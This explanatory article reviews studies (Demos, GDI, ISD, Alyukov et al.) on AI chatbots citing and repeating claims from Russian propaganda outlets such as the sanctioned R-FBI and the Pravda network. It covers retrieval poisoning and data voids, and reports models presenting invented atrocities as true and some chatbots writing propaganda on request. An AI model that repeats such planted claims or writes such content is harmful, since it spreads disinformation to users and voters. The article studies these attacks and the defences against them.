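The Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI) presents itself as an independent human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary force Wagner, founded it in 2021. Every Clock Tower X website, by contrast, carries a notice that it works for Israel. In July 2026, researchers at the British think tank Demos reported that five AI models all cited R-FBI favorably, and that 16.6% of the models' answers repeated or legitimized its claims. The researchers based every question on R-FBI's own articles, so this figure applies to people who already ask about those claims.

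The EU imposed sanctions on R-FBI on July 15, 2025. According to *Russian hybrid threats* (EEAS, 2025), an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service, R-FBI took part in many information operations against France and Ukraine, including one that accused French soldiers of kidnapping children from Niger after the 2023 military coup there. The sanctions freeze R-FBI's assets and ban anyone from funding it, but the announcement doesn't mention blocking its website.

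### How Demos tested five models

For the Demos report *GEO for Geopolitics*, Carl Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine selected 50 claims from ten R-FBI articles and wrote questions about them in English, German and French (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Another was that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency mining had drained the country's power grid.

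The researchers questioned GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, Mistral Small 3.2 and a Claude model. They collected 3,000 answers (Miller 2026, *AI Manipulation*). If they divided these evenly, each model gave four answers about each claim in each language (50 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 3,000).

They sorted the answers by how the model had handled R-FBI's material.

| What the model did | Share of answers | Approximate number |
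|---|---|---|
| Treated R-FBI's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated it uncritically or endorsed it | 16.6% | 498 |
| Discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% | 927 |
| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% | 1,560 |

In the first group, GPT-4.1 Mini cited an R-FBI article as evidence that processed human flesh had gone to army warehouses and shops, while a milder answer might present R-FBI's allegation as one side of a dispute. The 16.6% is therefore not the share of answers that presented a false claim as true. Adding the second group to get 47.5% would overstate the problem further, because an answer can omit the sanctions without presenting the claim as true.

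The 3,000 answers also concern only ten articles, and a model that treats a claim as true in English will probably do so in French too. The margin of error is therefore larger than the roughly 1.3 percentage points either way that would apply to 3,000 independent answers. A different ten articles could have produced a noticeably different rate.

### What the companies replied, and how models differ

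OpenAI told Euronews that Demos had tested a now-retired model that was available only through its API, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said the test used a raw model rather than its product Vibe Work, which has built-in reasoning. These objections are reasonable, since the API is a poor guide to which pages the ChatGPT website cites. But other companies build products on API models, so mistakes in these models can still reach the public.

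A person familiar with Anthropic said that the company has a team working against foreign influence operations and designed Claude to present a wide range of perspectives. This approach suits real disagreements, but it can backfire when one of the perspectives is based on an invented atrocity. Google and xAI had not replied when Euronews published its article.

Miller and Nilsson-Julien give one combined rate for the five models. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation websites, later compared Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Researchers asked both models about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. The table covers the 128 answers per model that concerned false or contested claims.

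| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Presented it as true, if repeated | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged or contradicted it, if repeated | 60% | 20% |
| Presented it as true, all 128 answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The models repeated the claims equally often, but Claude was much more likely to warn the reader. For example, the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defense Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes, but when the researchers asked it the question eight times, its answers ranged from denying the claim to stating it as fact.

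GDI also found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so a count of links would miss some of its sources.

### What questions taken from planted articles measure

A question based on an R-FBI article is a narrow query by construction. Honest news outlets have little reason to write about a human-meat trade that doesn't exist, so R-FBI and sites that copy it may supply most of the relevant pages. For the whole population of users, the chance of receiving an answer that legitimizes the claim is

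P(exposed) = P(asks about the claim) × P(answer legitimizes it given the question)

Demos measured only the second factor. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about Ukraine in one month, and 200 of them ask about the human-meat claim. If the 16.6% rate applies, about 33 people receive an answer that legitimizes the claim, or about one in 30,000 of those who asked about Ukraine. If the story spreads on social media and 20,000 people ask about it, about 3,320 receive such an answer, even though the rate has not changed.

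The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state or pro-Kremlin media. For *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited such media, according to Odessa Journal. The share was about 25% for manipulative questions and just over 10% for neutral ones. These figures cover only citations, but they suggest that even a neutral question about the war can bring up such sources.

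In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) studied how narrow a question has to be before chatbots repeat claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked sites, or link to those sites. They put 13 prompts about such claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, using the websites that ordinary users see. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the link to support the claim. Gemini gave about two thirds of the supporting answers, and Copilot gave nearly all the links.

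The chatbots linked to Pravda sites only in response to narrow questions. Five prompts used detailed claims found only in Pravda stories, and 20 of the 160 answers to them linked to the network. Another five prompts came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and 14 of the 160 answers to those included such links. The other three concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers linked to a Pravda site. With so few prompts, the exact rates mean little, but the pattern matches what the Fudan researchers found with their invented protocol.

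Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to see such content, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. This is usually true, but a propaganda campaign can increase the number of people who ask. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two Clemson University professors discuss their study of a Russian campaign called Storm-1516, in which they tracked its invented stories about Zelenskyy through social media and into Google searches. Social media posts can thus make people curious enough to ask a very specific question.

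An election can have the same effect. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from the Russia-linked video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Voters had an obvious reason to look up Talarico that week, and no one had had much time to publish a correction.

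### Did Russian operators aim at AI answers?

An R-FBI article is a planted page only if someone published it to steer AI answers. R-FBI may instead have written it for human readers, and the engines may have retrieved it because little else matched the question. The rate Demos measured would be the same in both cases, so evidence of intent has to come from other sources.

Miller reports that 98% of the R-FBI pages Demos audited placed no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract. The articles also contained many statistics, little hedging and made-up chains of sources, which can lead models to wrongly treat the articles as authoritative.

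The page setting is weak evidence. In flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post about the report, the author points out that a common WordPress plugin adds the setting automatically, and that it also appears on Demos's own page about the report and on the Euronews article. Siskind's *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* (2026), a warning about Russian influence from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, has it too. The value of such a clue depends on the ratio

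P(setting given that the publisher targets AI) / P(setting given that it does not)

If 98% of ordinary WordPress sites with the plugin have the same setting, the ratio is about 1 and the setting is not evidence of intent. Demos would need to compare R-FBI's pages with those of genuine human rights groups. The writing style is not evidence of intent either, because confident claims and invented witnesses were common in propaganda long before chatbots existed.

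The blog post's other main objection is that Demos couldn't tell whether the models had retrieved R-FBI's claims or learned them in training. When an answer links to an R-FBI article, the model probably retrieved the claim. But it may also have learned the claim in training, and Demos could have checked by asking the same questions with search switched off.

Leaked documents are more direct evidence that Russian operators are interested in AI. Siskind analyzes a collection of leaked Russian files, which the article's title calls an AI blueprint. Such plans can show what operators intended, but not whether they succeeded. Linking the plans to R-FBI would also require evidence that its staff followed them. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so internal claims of success warrant as much skepticism as GEO vendors' marketing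 claims.

Engines can also cite state media even when no operator has targeted the engines. FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) argues that most established news outlets block AI crawlers and that state-aligned media fill the gap. If so, an engine may cite a Russian outlet on a subject that good newspapers have covered thoroughly, because it can't access their coverage.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, although Alyukov and colleagues treat them as alternatives. Anyone who invents a detailed story creates a subject that no honest outlet has covered, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Their finding that links appear only with narrow questions is therefore to be expected from either accidental retrieval or a campaign that targets such questions.

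R-FBI publishes distinctive "investigations" under the name of a supposed human rights group, while the Pravda network republishes claims in enormous numbers. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* puts the average at about 18,000 articles for each false claim. NewsGuard believes the network targets chatbots rather than people, according to Axios's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Joseph Bodnar of ISD told Pulse-Z that the network was "playing a numbers game". The Fudan experiments suggest that choosing the right platform can matter more than volume, and R-FBI's ten articles were enough to influence some answers. But R-FBI also benefited from repetition, because the models cited its content through 437 different links on a network of sites that reinforced each other. Demos calls this practice "synthetic laundering"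 because it makes one source look like many.

### What blocking sanctioned domains can and can't do

An engine's operator can easily remove a known domain from its search results. This stops the engine from retrieving R-FBI's own pages and from lending R-FBI credibility by linking to them. But copies on other sites remain, and R-FBI can register a new domain faster than the EU can add one to a sanctions list.

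GDI tested a broader block by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, but it shows that excluding the sites doesn't reliably remove the claim. In the Volnoye example, the claim came from Russia's Defense Ministry, so any site that quoted the ministry could repeat it.

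If false pages are blocked and no honest page addresses the claim, the model also has to answer from only the question and its training. To address this, NewsGuard's product replaces false articles with a written correction. In a demonstration, several chatbots complied with a request to write an article advancing a Russian false claim for the Pravda network, while the version with NewsGuard's filters refused and debunked the claim. NewsGuard sells these filters, and the demonstration tested a request to write propaganda, not an ordinary question that triggers a search.

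A search block also doesn't affect what a model learned in training. DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl found Pravda articles and signs that models had absorbed some of the network's content.

Operators could also keep the pages available and label them. GDI argues that citing a sanctioned site isn't a problem if the answer names the source and puts its claims in context. The EU publishes the names of the organizations it sanctions, so an engine could match them to their websites and warn the reader whenever it cites one. This would tell readers about the sanctions in the 30.9% of answers that didn't mention them, at least when the engine cited R-FBI directly. To label copies on other sites, the engine would have to recognize R-FBI's text.
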